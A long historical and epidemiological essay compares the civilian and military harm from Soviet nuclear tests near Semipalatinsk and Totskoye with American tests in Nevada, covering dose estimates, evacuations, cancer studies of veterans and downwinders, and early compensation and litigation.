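The first test took place on a rainy, windy morning. Kassenova (2009) writes that the people in charge knew this weather would make fallout more dangerous to residents but went ahead for military and political reasons. Balmukhanov, Abdrakhmanov and colleagues (2006) report in *Medical Effects and Dosimetric Data from Nuclear Tests* that winds at lower levels differed from the forecast, and the cloud passed over more densely populated areas. At the average wind speed, fallout took about two and a half hours to reach Dolon, 118 kilometers away. That was enough time to get people indoors, but nobody warned them.

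Balmukhanov and colleagues claim that between 80,000 and 100,000 people each received at least 160 rem, which would have made many of them seriously ill. This cannot be right, since their own table gives doses of less than 35 R for many of the villages. They also report that local health workers saw burns and hair loss in people who had been working outdoors. Logachev, Mikhalikhina and colleagues (1998) present the official Russian view in *Population Health in Regions Adjacent to the Semipalatinsk Nuclear Test Site*, and say that medical surveys never found a case of radiation sickness. But after the 1949 test, doctors examined only ten residents, all in Kanonerka and only once, so they would have missed most cases. If the outdoor dose in Dolon was about 50 rad, it probably caused changes in people's blood but was unlikely to cause widespread vomiting.

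The 1951 cloud went south over Kainar. Villagers told Balmukhanov that adobe walls and telegraph poles fell, the sky turned dark and a sticky, pale dust settled on their skin. They watched with more curiosity than fear, since no one had warned them. Officials put the explosion 150 kilometers from Kainar, but villagers believe it was about 50 kilometers away.

Published dose estimates for the village of Kainar range from 7 rad, by Moscow's Institute of Biophysics in 1980, to 166 rad, by Balmukhanov. A retired officer from the test site had estimated 41.5 rad, and Balmukhanov multiplied that by four because nobody had evacuated the village. The 2025 estimate of 21 rad is better supported than either.

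People in the Kainar study group received an average thyroid dose of only 2.7 rad from fallout on the ground, but about 120 rad from food and air. Kazakh families drank fresh or fermented mare's milk, which contained almost eight times as much radioactive iodine as cow's milk because mares produce much less milk than cows. Kainar would have seemed much less exposed than Dolon from radiation meter readings alone, although its children's thyroid doses were nearly as high.

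### 1953: a late evacuation

The August 1953 test was the first Soviet thermonuclear explosion. Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the bomb and later a dissident, recalled that the scientists had been too absorbed in the technical problem to think about fallout. In Kassenova's account to Qalam, a ministry official, apparently named Gavrilov, asked at the last moment what would happen to the people nearby. Military officers were furious. They chose to move the villagers rather than delay the test to make it safer.

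Balmukhanov describes an evacuation that year in which each truck carried two bottles of vodka, a loaf of bread and a few cans of food. Soldiers unloaded the families on open steppe 80 to 100 kilometers away.

Accounts of what happened next contradict each other. Balmukhanov and colleagues write that the wind blew twice as fast as forecast and changed direction, so within two or three hours the cloud reached evacuees who had gathered in Karaul. Drozdovitch and colleagues report that people from the villages of Karaul, Sarzhal and Kengirbai went west into another province, and that monitors detected no fallout anywhere the evacuees stayed. Both accounts could be partly true if people from nearer villages stopped in Karaul before officials realized it was also in danger. A doctor told Kassenova that nobody knew whether the evacuees had gone upwind or downwind.

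The evacuation probably protected most of those who left in time. Sarzhal's residents stayed away for 16 days, or 19 according to Logachev and colleagues. At the usual rate of decay, 16 days away would have spared them about four-fifths of the first year's outdoor dose. Less than a tenth of the iodine-131 would have remained on the grass when they returned. Average thyroid doses in Sarzhal and Karaul were 21 and 15 rad, far below Kainar's, although the 1953 bomb was ten times as powerful as the 1951 bomb.

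Boris Gusev, who later directed a radiation institute in Kazakhstan, estimated a much higher dose of about 80 rad in the year after people came home. He had readings of 40 to 60 milliroentgens an hour from the first days after their return. With normal decay, those readings imply 20 to 35 R outdoors over the year, so his estimate looks too high. But even the lower figure is several times what the AEC permitted.

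Not everyone was evacuated from Karaul before the cloud arrived. Drozdovitch and colleagues cite a count of 191 people still there, while Balmukhanov gives about 60. According to Balmukhanov, officials measured the radioactivity on these people's skin and clothing and took blood samples every few hours. He concluded that this was "a premeditated experiment". The tests do not prove intent. A doctor would also order repeated blood tests for someone who had just received a large dose, and a rushed evacuation could easily have left people behind. But officials kept the results secret, so the people tested could not use them to seek treatment.

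Balmukhanov says that the military evacuated only zones where it expected more than 200 rad, although the permitted dose for civilians was 50 rad a year. If he is right, people in zones with expected doses between these figures were left at home despite being over the government's own limit. His account is fairly direct evidence of underweighting because it compares what officials did with their own standard. However, it comes from one man, and the government had ended his research on the tests.

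### Ust-Kamenogorsk, 1956

In August 1956, a fast wind carried fallout from a nuclear test about 300 kilometers east to the industrial city of Ust-Kamenogorsk, where radiation rose to almost a hundred times its normal level. No one was evacuated before the test. Doctors from the Institute of Biophysics began examining residents on September 5, twelve days after the test, and continued through the period when radiation sickness could have appeared. Logachev and colleagues say the doctors found no cases.

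Decades later, press accounts reported that 638 people had been hospitalized in the city with radiation poisoning. That number is hard to reconcile with the reported radiation level. Background radiation near the test site is 15 to 18 microroentgens an hour, so a hundredfold rise means less than 2 milliroentgens an hour. Even if someone took that reading as late as September 5, normal decay would imply a total outdoor dose of about 6 R, far below the 25 rem at which symptoms begin. Some neighborhoods may have received much more than others, and doctors may have admitted people for observation. But widespread radiation sickness seems unlikely unless the reading was badly wrong.

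The expedition was the first in a series. In the summer of 1958, a team of 161 physicians and other specialists examined 1,138 people in 19 settlements and took 4,116 environmental samples. Residents of Dolon first saw these doctors that year, nine years after the fallout. The health ministry then decided to send an expedition every two years. Atmospheric testing continued through 1962, apart from a pause that began in late 1958.

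### The brucellosis clinic

The Soviet health ministry had ordered two clinics in March 1956, five months before the Ust-Kamenogorsk fallout. It closed Dispensary No. 3, in Ust-Kamenogorsk, in 1960. The other, in Semipalatinsk, became known as Anti-Brucellosis Dispensary No. 4. People catch brucellosis from livestock and raw milk, so a clinic for it would have attracted little notice in herding country.

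The dispensary's real work was to record the effects of radiation. Kassenova told Qalam that it monitored 10,000 rural residents and a similar number of people from other regions. Balmukhanov and colleagues describe a later program, begun in 1972, that registered about 20,000 people from contaminated areas and 10,000 others for comparison. Each year, staff also analyzed more than 1,500 samples of soil, plants, water and food. They set up permanent radiation detectors in several villages and studied generations of local rodents.

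The clinic had only about 15 or 20 beds. Kassenova says its purpose was to collect data in case of nuclear war, while Logachev and colleagues present it as a public health service. It kept its findings from local health authorities, who might have used them to warn families about milk. Officials also forbade local doctors to diagnose cancer, so a patient dying of stomach cancer was recorded as having "stomach illness".

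Kazakh doctors carried out their own studies. In 1955 Balmukhanov saw shepherds in Dolon and Sarzhal with patchy hair loss and skin lesions, which reminded him of reports from Hiroshima. He returned the next year with a team of six doctors. From 1957 Bakhia Atchabarov led larger expeditions, which recorded bleeding, skin changes and extreme fatigue. His teams also found that milk from a farm in Sarzhal contained 70 times the national average of strontium-90, a long-lived radioactive element that collects in bone. At Balmukhanov's urging, Kazakhstan's Academy of Sciences wrote to the Soviet defense ministry about the harm to residents' health.

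Moscow summoned the Kazakh researchers to a closed conference, where scientists from the Institute of Biophysics attacked their methods. In 1959 the authorities dismissed Balmukhanov's team and banned him from visiting Semipalatinsk. Logachev and colleagues still called the Kazakh conclusions "tendentious" in 1998, because the doctors had blamed radiation without considering poor food, bad water and infectious disease.

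The criticism has some merit. Fatigue and bleeding gums have many causes in a poor village, and the doses now estimated for Kainar are too low to explain acute illness there. Balmukhanov and colleagues later acknowledged that most of the conditions they described had other possible causes. But the Soviet government could have looked for the answer by paying for a better study with well-matched villages. Instead, it ended the expeditions and classified their twelve volumes of findings. Kassenova reports that these became public only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Some of the volumes Balmukhanov's team submitted to the health ministry are no longer available.

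### Totskoye, September 14, 1954

The Soviet army's exercise at Totskoye was much larger than any at Desert Rock. A bomber dropped a bomb of about 40 kilotons, which exploded some 350 meters above the ground. Roughly 45,000 troops then maneuvered in the area. The largest American mock attack in the spring of 1953 involved 2,475 men.

The explosion's scaled height was about 100, well above the Soviet threshold for a surface explosion. Troops at Totskoye therefore faced less danger from fallout than the Americans who had waited in trenches near tower shots the year before, though neutrons would still have made soil near ground zero radioactive. The soldiers had gas masks and protective capes. They had to promise to keep the exercise secret, reportedly for 25 years, which made it hard for them to tell a doctor about it. Their individual doses remain largely unknown, so nobody can say whether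 the height of the explosion protected them well enough.

Civilians near Totskoye seem to have received more help than anyone near Nevada or Semipalatinsk. According to Wavell Room, a British military website, people living within about 5 miles (8 kilometers) of the target could choose a free furnished apartment elsewhere or a cash payment. Log houses in three of their villages burned down. Families between 5 and 12 miles away could stay, and the government built them a fallout shelter and gave them an insurance policy. People farther out were told to stay indoors.

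If this account is accurate, Soviet officials knew how to protect civilians and were willing to spend the money to do it. But Totskoye was a single explosion planned well in advance. The same measures at Semipalatinsk would have had to cover scores of tests and a much larger area.

### Precautions and complaints in the two countries

Early Soviet dose limits were far looser than the AEC's, which allowed people near its site 3.9 R a year. Balmukhanov gives the Soviet limit for civilians as 50 rad a year until 1956, then 5, and 0.5 from 1960. Logachev's report puts the original limit, set in 1946, at 60 rem a year for both workers and the public. Under the early limits, officials could let fallout reach Kainar five times between 1951 and 1955 without necessarily breaking their own rules.

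The Soviet Union also exploded much bigger bombs near its villages than the United States did at home. The United States tested its largest weapons in the Pacific, where other people bore the risk, and the AEC's 1954 rules allowed no more than 50 kilotons on a 500-foot (152-meter) tower. The Soviet thermonuclear bomb of 1953 yielded eight times that limit on a tower a fifth as high.

In some respects Soviet practice was more careful than American practice. Officials evacuated three villages in 1953, three months after the AEC relied on radio announcements to get people in St. George indoors. They later halved the yield of a 3-megaton thermonuclear bomb, partly to limit fallout, and dropped it from an aircraft, according to *Sakharov's turning point* (2014). Even so, the reduced yield was about twenty times that of the largest open-air test in Nevada. Soviet doctors also examined villagers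 regularly from 1956, but the villagers could not see their results and so benefited little.

Both governments played down the danger, but Americans had more ways to object. The Iron County Record questioned the AEC's assurances within days of the Harry test, ranchers sued the government, and Senator Anderson asked whether the larger tests should leave Nevada. These challenges did not stop the tests, but AEC commissioners repeatedly worried that public anger would make them lose the site, which gave them a reason to wait for better weather.

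Soviet officials had little cause for such worry until protests began in 1989. When local governors in Kazakhstan asked for help, they did not get it, and the military denied that the tests did any harm. After the 1953 explosion, Sakharov began to voice concern about the casualties. According to Kassenova, an officer asked him why he was so worried, since "casualties are normal in wartime".

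## How much disease did the tests cause?

The American tests probably caused about a hundred cancer deaths among the troops who took part. They may also have caused from 11,000 to 212,000 thyroid cancers among civilians, most of them curable. Fallout may have killed more people in a few villages near Semipalatinsk than the American tests killed among all the troops. Researchers calculated these figures from estimated doses. They have also looked for the extra cases in death records and medical examinations, with much less success.

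### Why a hundred deaths can go unnoticed

ACHRE estimated the toll among American participants in 1995:

220,000 people × 0.6 rem × 8 deaths per 10,000 person-rem ≈ 106 deaths

The 0.6 rem figure is the average film badge reading, and ACHRE assumed that men without badges had received about the same dose. The committee put the random error in the risk estimate at a factor of 1.4, which gives a range of about 75 to 150 deaths. It thought errors in the doses might matter more.

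About 48,000 of the 220,000 would die of cancer anyway. In a group this size, chance alone typically moves that total up or down by about 200. Someone who counted 48,106 cancer deaths could not tell whether radiation had caused any of them.

About 1,200 men received more than 5 rem, averaging 8.1 rem. The same formula predicts about eight extra deaths among them, on top of the roughly 260 expected without the radiation. The total would typically vary by about 14 through chance alone. The next table shows how the predictions change if the recorded doses were too low.

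| True doses | Average for all participants | Extra deaths among 220,000 | Extra deaths among the 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 0.6 rem | 106 | 8 |
| Twice as high | 1.2 rem | 211 | 16 |
| Five times as high | 3 rem | 528 | 39 |

At five times the recorded doses, the excess would be larger than chance usually produces. But 528 deaths is only 1.1 percent of 48,000, so researchers would need to know almost exactly how many of these men would have died of cancer without the tests. They can't know that, because soldiers are healthier than other men when they enlist and many of them smoke.

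Researchers looked for leukemia first because it is easier to study. It is normally rare, radiation raises its risk more than that of most other cancers, and the extra cases appear within a few years.

### The Smoky cluster

After a veteran claimed in 1976 that the 1957 Smoky test had caused his leukemia, the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) traced other men who had been there. *Leukemia among participants in military maneuvers at a nuclear bomb test* reported nine leukemia cases among 3,224 men, compared with 3.5 expected from national rates. The count later rose to ten, compared with 4.0 expected. The men had slightly fewer cancers overall than expected, 112 compared with 117.5.

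Ten or more cases would occur by chance in fewer than one such group in a hundred. But one of the ten was apparently the man whose claim had started the investigation, and another was a pilot who may not have been at the test. Without them the count is eight, and a count that high would occur by chance about one time in twenty. Troops attended dozens of other tests, so one or two groups might well show an excess that large even if radiation had harmed nobody.

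*Mortality among Military Participants at the 1957 PLUMBBOB Nuclear Weapons Test Series* (2016) followed 12,219 veterans of those tests through 2010, including 3,020 from the Smoky test. By then 27 Smoky veterans had died of leukemia, not counting one slow-growing type. Their death rate from leukemia was 1.89 times the national rate, while the rate among the other veterans was slightly below it. But men with higher estimated doses were no more likely to die of leukemia than men with lower ones. The Smoky veterans also died more often of accidents, kidney disease, and respiratory cancers, including lung cancer, so smoking and other habits may explain part of the excess.

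Radiation is unlikely to explain the leukemia deaths among the Smoky men unless the dose records are badly wrong. Bone marrow doses in the 1957 series averaged 0.32 rad. By ACHRE's risk estimate, that dose would cause less than one extra death from all cancers combined among these men, but about 13 more than expected died of leukemia alone. For radiation to account for those deaths, the men's true average dose would have to be more than fifteen times the estimate, or a few men would have to have received very large unrecorded doses.

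### Fifteen thousand men who were never there

After the CDC reported the cluster, the Defense Nuclear Agency asked the National Academy of Sciences to study a much larger group. The Academy's researchers examined deaths among about 47,000 participants in five test series. In 1985 they confirmed the leukemia excess at Smoky but found no consistent excess elsewhere. Overall, participants had died of cancer less often than other American men.

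In July 1989 the Defense Nuclear Agency discovered that it had given the Academy the wrong names. According to GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors, 14,854 of the men in the study had not taken part in the tests, and 28,215 men who had taken part were left out. ACHRE gives lower figures, 4,500 and 15,000. GAO's count of omitted men includes 10,775 from the 1953 series. The Army compiled its list for that series without the Desert Rock records and had to guess.

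The military had compiled the lists of participants under pressure from Congress, veterans and the press. Inexperienced staff sometimes listed every member of a unit when only some had gone. A fire in 1973 had also destroyed more than 16 million Army service records. Errors in the lists would have hidden some of any harm. If radiation had raised participants' cancer deaths by 10 percent, a study in which almost a third of the men had never been near a test would show an increase of only about 7 percent.

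The Defense Nuclear Agency kept sending the study's conclusions to people who asked about the tests until August 1991, two years after it had found the errors. It then stopped sending them rather than add a warning, which officials thought "would only raise questions about the flaws in the report". Officials had also told GAO that corrected lists would not change the conclusions. They turned out to be largely right, though they could not have known this in 1991.

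*The Five Series Study*, published by the National Academies in 2000, replaced the flawed work. It compared 68,168 participants with 64,781 similar servicemen who had not attended any test, which was fairer than comparing soldiers with civilians. The two groups had similar death rates, both overall and from cancer. Participants were 14 percent more likely to die of leukemia, or about 25 extra deaths, but chance could explain a difference that small.

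The National Academies researchers would have needed about four times as many men, or about 270,000, for a 14 percent difference to be statistically significant. That is more than took part in all the American atmospheric tests. They found a statistically significant leukemia excess among men who had been in Nevada, but they had not planned that comparison in advance, and researchers who make enough comparisons will find some differences by chance. They also could not check whether leukemia rose with dose, because their advisers judged the military's dose records unfit for this.

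### What better doses showed

In the largest mortality study of American atomic veterans so far, researchers later recalculated doses from military records and followed 114,270 participants, including men who had been at Trinity, through 2010. Bone marrow doses averaged about 0.6 rad. Men with higher doses were no more likely to die of leukemia, which killed 710 participants, or of heart disease or cancers of the lung, prostate or brain.

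That result limits how much leukemia the tests could have caused. The highest estimate consistent with the data is that 10 rad raises a man's risk of dying of leukemia by a third. The average dose would then raise that risk by about 2 percent, and radiation would have caused roughly 14 of the 710 deaths.

This limit would still hold if every dose were too low by the same factor, because the researchers compared men with higher and lower doses. Random errors are a bigger problem. If the records gave a man his platoon's average dose when he had stood in much heavier fallout, some high-dose men would be counted as low-dose, and a real trend would look weaker. Such errors must be common, since most men in 1953 did not have their own badge.

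After 50 years, the veterans' cancer death rate was 10 percent higher than that of other American men, mainly because of cancers linked to smoking. The military had put cigarettes in their rations. Their death rate from mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, was 56 percent above the national rate, and many of them had served on ships insulated with asbestos. The effects of cigarettes and asbestos are therefore clearer in the death records than those of radiation.

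Even large studies produce odd results. *Ionizing radiation exposure during adulthood*, a review of brain tumor research, reports that American test veterans with higher doses were significantly less likely to die of brain cancer. Radiation almost certainly did not protect them, so the result must come from chance or faulty dose estimates. In the same review, British test veterans had about the same rate of brain cancer as other British servicemen.

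Smaller studies are even harder to interpret. Among 8,554 sailors at the 1958 Hardtack tests in the Pacific, deaths from all causes were 10 percent higher than among comparable veterans, and deaths from digestive cancers were 47 percent higher. National Academies' *Mortality of Veteran Participants in the CROSSROADS Nuclear Test* (1996) notes that these sailors showed no excess of leukemia or of cancer overall. ACHRE reports a 42 percent excess of cancer among the 1,094 sailors with doses above 1 rem. But even if each had received 5 rem, the risk estimate would predict only about four extra cancer deaths over their lifetimes, an increase of about 2 percent.

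An early British study counted 28 cases of leukemia and multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer, among test veterans and only six in a comparison group. The difference is not strong evidence that the tests caused these cancers, because the veterans' rates were only slightly above the British average, while the comparison group's were far below it. A Canadian study found no difference, but with 954 participants it could have detected only a very large one.

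Most veterans' recorded doses were too small to add much to such research. Cassagne, Grandjean and Ségala (2026) studied 26,514 French veterans who had been monitored during tests in the Pacific and found that only 8 percent had ever had a reading above 0.02 rem. Pooling many groups may do more to pin down the risk at low doses. The Million Person Study combines more than 30 groups of American workers and veterans, according to ORISE, a research institute at Oak Ridge. It still cannot recover doses that nobody measured at the tests.

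The harm to American troops was therefore probably small on average but uneven. A man who received 0.6 rem had about a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying of a cancer caused by the tests, compared with about 1 in 50 for the volunteer officers.

### Leukemia in southwestern Utah

Washington County, which includes St. George, had about 10,500 residents during the tests. One official estimate put people's fallout exposure in St. George at about 3 R by September 1955. If everyone in the county received 3 rem, the risk estimate predicts 25 extra cancer deaths. About 2,000 residents would die of cancer anyway, and a number that size typically varies by about 40 by chance.

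*Cancer Incidence in an Area of Radioactive Fallout* (Johnson, 1984) nevertheless reported 288 cancers among 4,125 people from Mormon families in southwestern Utah, when rates among all Utah Mormons predicted 179. Comparing them with other Mormons was sensible because Mormons smoke and drink less than other Americans. But at 3 rem each, the risk estimate predicts only about ten extra cancer deaths in this group over their lifetimes. Nonfatal cancers cannot account for the gap between ten deaths and 109 extra cases. Either the families received several times the official dose, or Johnson's method of identifying cases inflated the count.

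Studies of leukemia also disagreed. Estimates of the increase in the counties with the most fallout ranged from 1.5-fold to 5.3-fold, and critics questioned whether there had been any increase. *Childhood leukemia and fallout from the Nevada nuclear tests* examined national death records from 1950 to 1978 and found no pattern that matched the fallout. It attributed the apparent increase to southern Utah's leukemia rate returning to normal after being unusually low from 1944 to 1949.

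Another weakness of the early studies was that they assigned exposure by the county where a person died, even if that person had lived elsewhere during the tests. *Leukemia in Utah and radioactive fallout from the Nevada test site* (1990) corrected this. Its researchers found out where each subject had lived and estimated the fallout dose to their bone marrow. They then compared the doses of 1,177 people who had died of leukemia with those of 5,330 who had died of other causes.

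Overall, leukemia was slightly more common at higher doses, but chance could explain the difference. The increase was clearest for acute leukemia among people in the high-dose group who were under 20 at the time of the fallout and died before 1964. Testing many subgroups will produce some striking results by chance, but studies of other irradiated populations suggest that this is the subgroup where the effect should appear. The finding is therefore the best evidence that Nevada fallout caused some childhood leukemia. The number of cases was probably small, since leukemia is rare in children and few people lived in the most contaminated counties.

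### The AEC and the Utah health studies of 1965

Federal researchers had begun looking for such effects much earlier, and the AEC tried to influence their work. In 1965, scientists at the National Institutes of Health proposed examining about 2,000 schoolchildren in Washington County. Four physicians and four dentists would spend two school weeks checking the children's thyroids, teeth, eyes and sense of taste. Meanwhile, Edward Weiss of the Public Health Service was writing a paper on leukemia deaths in the area.

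In *PHS Studies in Utah*, a memo dated August 27, Dunning (1965) told Dwight Ink, an assistant general manager of the AEC, that he had found what he considered fallacies in the proposal for the study. He and Charles Dunham, a senior AEC official, had concluded that trying to stop the study "might do more harm than good to the Commission". Instead, Dunning had telephoned Weiss and suggested that there were better reasons than fallout for doing it. After seeing Weiss's leukemia paper and learning of a planned press release, Dunning now proposed that AEC staff set out their objections more formally, which he thought might avert "a potential fallout scare".

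Some of the objections were sound. In an unsent letter to Weiss, Dunning pointed out that most of the fallout in southern Utah had come down in 1953. If the researchers grouped together everyone exposed from 1951 to 1962, he argued, they would dilute the most important data and might hide any harm to children. He also warned that so few children had been exposed that the study was unlikely to give a definite answer.

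But Dunning judged the studies partly by their value to the AEC. He supported the thyroid examinations because he hoped for "a better response to the allegations" that fallout caused thyroid cancer. He was less willing to support the other examinations, partly because he saw no compelling public relations need for them.

The draft letter also shows that Dunning knew about the estimate, based on Knapp's work, that infants' thyroids had received 120 to 440 rads. He dismissed it as the work of one person whose methods a committee had criticized. He had good reason to doubt the exact figure, but he already knew that infants' thyroid doses were a concern when he left thyroids out of his 1968 account of the Harry test.

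On September 1, the White House science adviser's office asked what the government would owe if the examinations found illness that radiation might have caused. Officials discussed the studies the next day with lawyers present. Dunning attacked the leukemia paper and the choice of Safford, Arizona, as the comparison town. The officials agreed that the AEC would suggest changes to the wording of both the paper and the press release. The final version of Weiss (1965), *Leukemia Mortality in Southwestern Utah*, is dated September 14, and the press release came out two days later.

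The AEC did not suppress the research. Doctors went on to examine about 2,200 children in Washington County and 1,400 in Arizona, according to the Public Health Service's *Thyroid abnormalities revealed by field study of Utah and Arizona students*. Three physicians examined each child separately, and the early results counted only abnormalities that at least two found. The design was careful, but the planners had expected fewer than 20 thyroid abnormalities. With so few cases, a handful of misdiagnoses could create or erase a difference between the two places.

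### Thyroid cancer across the country

Iodine-131 probably caused much more disease than the radiation that badges and meters recorded. In 1997 the National Cancer Institute published estimates of the thyroid doses Americans had received from the Nevada tests, mostly through milk. Its staff calculated that these doses could cause between 11,300 and 212,000 thyroid cancers, with a central estimate of 49,000 (Los Angeles Times, 2003).

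The range is so wide because the institute had to estimate how much iodine fell in each county, how much of it reached milk, how much milk children drank and how many cancers a given dose would cause, and each estimate added uncertainty. *Exposure of the American People to Iodine-131 from Nevada Nuclear-Bomb Tests* (1999), a review of this work by the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, found that the doses were high enough to have caused extra thyroid cancers and to go on causing them, though nobody could say how many. By then the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident had shown conclusively that iodine-131 causes thyroid cancer.

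Most people survive thyroid cancer. CancerNetwork reported that about 16,100 people in the United States would be diagnosed with it in 1997 and 1,230 would die of it, or about one death for every 13 diagnoses. At that ratio, 49,000 cancers would mean about 3,700 deaths, and the full range of cancer estimates would mean about 900 to 16,000. Even the lowest figure is more than eight times the estimated toll among the troops. Many survivors also needed surgery and lifelong medication.

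Researchers have not been able to find these cancers in national statistics. Americans who were children during the tests would develop about 500,000 thyroid cancers even without the fallout, so the central estimate is an increase of about 10 percent. An increase that size might be detectable if part of the country had received no fallout, but virtually every county received some. Many children of the period also had medical X-rays strong enough to cause thyroid cancer. The National Cancer Institute looked for higher cancer rates in places with higher average doses, but its director, Richard Klausner, said it had found no such pattern.

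That failure is weak evidence against the estimate. A county's average dose is a poor guide to a particular child's dose, since one family might keep a cow while its neighbors bought milk from far away. People also moved in the decades between the fallout and their cancer. Still, an increase near the top of the range would be about 40 percent, which would be harder to miss. The true number is therefore more likely to be in the tens of thousands than near 212,000.

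### The villages around Semipalatinsk

Doses near Semipalatinsk were much higher, so an increase in cancer should be easier to detect there. But Dispensary No. 4 kept its findings secret, and studies done since the Soviet collapse have had to rely on uncertain dose estimates and incomplete death records.

In 2005, Bauer and colleagues reported that deaths from solid tumors rose steeply with dose among people who had lived near the site. *Radiation Exposure and Cancer Mortality* (Dyussupov, Kissina and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the result as an increase of 177 percent for every 100 rem. ACHRE's risk estimate implies only about 40 percent. Either the villagers' true doses were much higher than the estimates, or other differences between the villages account for much of the cancer.

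Dyussupov and colleagues also carried out a new study, comparing 1,714 cancer deaths in villages that had received heavy fallout, including Dolon, Kainar, Karaul and Sarzhal, with 478 in Kokpekty, a less contaminated district. Some of their age-adjusted results appear below.

| Period | Cancer deaths per 100,000 people a year, exposed villages | Kokpekty | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949–54 | 187 | 37 | 5.1 |
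| 1965–69 | 441 | 72 | 6.1 |
| 1985–89 | 264 | 113 | 2.3 |
| 2005–09 | 350 | 273 | 1.3 |
| 2020 onward | 338 | 153 | 2.2 |

Radiation cannot explain the ratio for 1949–54, because solid tumors usually take at least ten years to develop and the main fallout did not reach Karaul and Sarzhal until August 1953. The exposed villages must already have had more cancer, or more complete records of it. Kokpekty's recorded rate also rose more than sevenfold by 2005–09, which suggests that doctors there had missed or failed to record many early cancers.

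The villages differed in other ways too. Asians, mostly Kazakhs, made up 82 percent of the cancer deaths in the exposed group and 64 percent in Kokpekty, and the researchers had no information on smoking or diet. *Long-Term Exposure to Ionizing Radiation from the Semipalatinsk Nuclear Test Site*, a November 2025 study of heart disease, found that infectious diseases also caused a larger share of deaths in the exposed group. Poverty and poor medical care are more likely reasons for that than fallout. Balmukhanov and colleagues also compared contaminated villages with Kokpekty, so their finding of much worse health in the contaminated villages has some of the same problems.

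Comparing people by individual dose is a better test. After adjusting for age, sex and birth year, Dyussupov and colleagues found that cancer rose with dose. Their model predicts that cancer accounts for about 17 percent of deaths among people with almost no dose and 25 percent among those who received 100 rem. This increase of about half is similar to what ACHRE's risk estimate predicts and far smaller than the sixfold difference between districts.

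But the doses are probably too high. The registry's median for the exposed group is 86 rem, based on external radiation alone. Stepanenko and colleagues' outdoor estimates for Dolon, Kainar, Karaul and Sarzhal are all lower than that, and people who spent part of the day indoors would have received even less. Under ACHRE's risk estimate, radiation would account for about 500 of the 1,714 cancer deaths at 86 rem, and about 300 at half that dose. Even the lower figure, from a few villages, is almost three times the number ACHRE predicted for all 220,000 American participants.

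This calculation leaves out most of the harm from milk. Dyussupov and colleagues excluded internal doses, saying these could not be reconstructed, although Drozdovitch and colleagues had published thyroid doses the year before. Only eight people in the exposed group had died of thyroid cancer. Most patients survive the disease, so a study of deaths would miss nearly all the cases that radioactive milk caused.

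Even the number of people exposed across the region is disputed. Kazakhstan's president Nursultan Nazarbayev put it at half a million in 1994, while Dyussupov and colleagues cite official estimates of 1.5 million. Because so many doses are unknown, officials could deny harm with little fear of being proved wrong, and campaigners' very large claims are almost as hard to disprove.

Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organization, estimates that nuclear tests by all countries have contributed to at least four million premature deaths, Firstpost reports. At ACHRE's rate, four million cancer deaths would require a collective dose of five billion person-rem. That is about 1.7 rem for each of the roughly three billion people alive in 1960, nearly three times the average badge reading of the American troops at the tests. The estimate therefore looks too high unless it includes many deaths from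 other diseases, or deaths in generations not yet born.

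## When did governments admit harm, and what have they paid?

American officials began preparing for veterans' radiation claims in 1947, more than three years before the first Nevada test. But Congress did not offer atomic veterans payment without proof of cause until 1988. It first offered such payment to downwinders in 1990, after a federal appeals court had blocked their lawsuits. Kazakhstan passed a compensation law in 1992, the year after it closed the Semipalatinsk site. In both countries, many people have received money without having to show that radiation made them ill, but official admissions that the government did wrong are much rarer.

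### Preparing for claims in 1947

In the summer of 1946, the United States exploded two bombs among target ships at Bikini, in a series called Crossroads. The ships became so contaminated that the medical director, Stafford Warren, expected "difficult and expensive medico legal problems" if the Navy put crews back on them or sold them for scrap. (Shields Warren, who later objected to moving troops closer, was a different doctor.)

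That fall General Paul Hawley, who ran the Veterans Administration (VA), began to worry about what atomic energy would mean for his agency. In August 1947 he met with medical officials from the armed services and the Public Health Service, and with General Leslie Groves, who had led the wartime project to build the bomb. According to ACHRE, Groves was reportedly "very much afraid" of claims from the men at Bikini.

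The officials set up an advisory committee and gave it a vague name, the Central Advisory Committee, because they did not want to publicize that veterans might file claims for radiation injuries. The committee recommended that the VA create an Atomic Medicine Division, keep its existence confidential and publicize a radioisotope program instead.

George Lyon, a doctor who had worked at Crossroads, took charge of the VA's work on atomic medicine. A 1959 memo recommending him for an award praised him for keeping classified records that were "essential to proper evaluation of claims of radiation injury". ACHRE could not find or identify these records. The VA's inspector general later concluded that the feared claims from Crossroads never arrived and that the confidential division never began work. Lyon may have kept the records without the division, but nobody has explained what they were.

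In August 1952 the Defense Department asked for Lyon's comments on an Army proposal to stop keeping detailed statistics on soldiers' radiation exposure. The department explained in its letter that officials had originally wanted the statistics to protect the government if large numbers of veterans sued over "real or imagined" exposure in an atomic war. It did not give sick veterans' need for proof as a reason for keeping dose records. The following spring, the Army sent thousands of men into the Nevada trenches without film badges. The letter does not show that the Army wanted to deprive veterans of evidence, since missing records could also weaken the government's defense.

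ACHRE concluded that the government and its experts were strongly concerned about long-term harm to servicemen before the tests of the 1950s. They therefore foresaw delayed illness, though nobody knew how common it would be. Fear of lawsuits alone does not show that officials expected harm, since Groves may have expected claims from men he thought unharmed.

### The hearings of 1979

The claims became a national issue in the late 1970s. In 1977 newspapers reported leukemia among men who had been at the Smoky test and among people in southern Utah. In April 1979 House and Senate committees held joint hearings in Salt Lake City, and federal agencies released many of the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) files. Congress had abolished the AEC in 1974 and given its work to other agencies, so few of the officials releasing the files had made the decisions described in them.

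In August 1980 a House subcommittee published a report, *The Forgotten Guinea Pigs*, which concluded that the AEC had put the testing program ahead of the health of people downwind, and that the government had disregarded and suppressed evidence of harm to people as well as sheep. It also described Americans as the only victims of American nuclear weapons since the Second World War, which overlooked the Marshall Islanders. The report had no legal force, and downwinders who wanted compensation still had to sue.

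### Allen v. United States

Nearly 1,200 people sued the US government over about 500 deaths and injuries that they blamed on fallout from nuclear tests in Nevada. Judge Bruce Jenkins of the federal court in Utah tried 24 of their claims as test cases. The trial lasted thirteen weeks and produced more than 54,000 pages of exhibits, and Jenkins took another seventeen months to decide. In May 1984 he ruled for the government on fourteen claims and against it on nine, and left one open.

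People can sue the federal government only where Congress allows it. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets them sue over injuries caused by negligent federal employees. But it exempts any "discretionary function", meaning a choice the law leaves to officials' judgment, even if they abuse that discretion. Jenkins distinguished the high-level decision to test from carrying out the tests. He found the government liable because test staff had not monitored fallout fully or given residents the information they needed.

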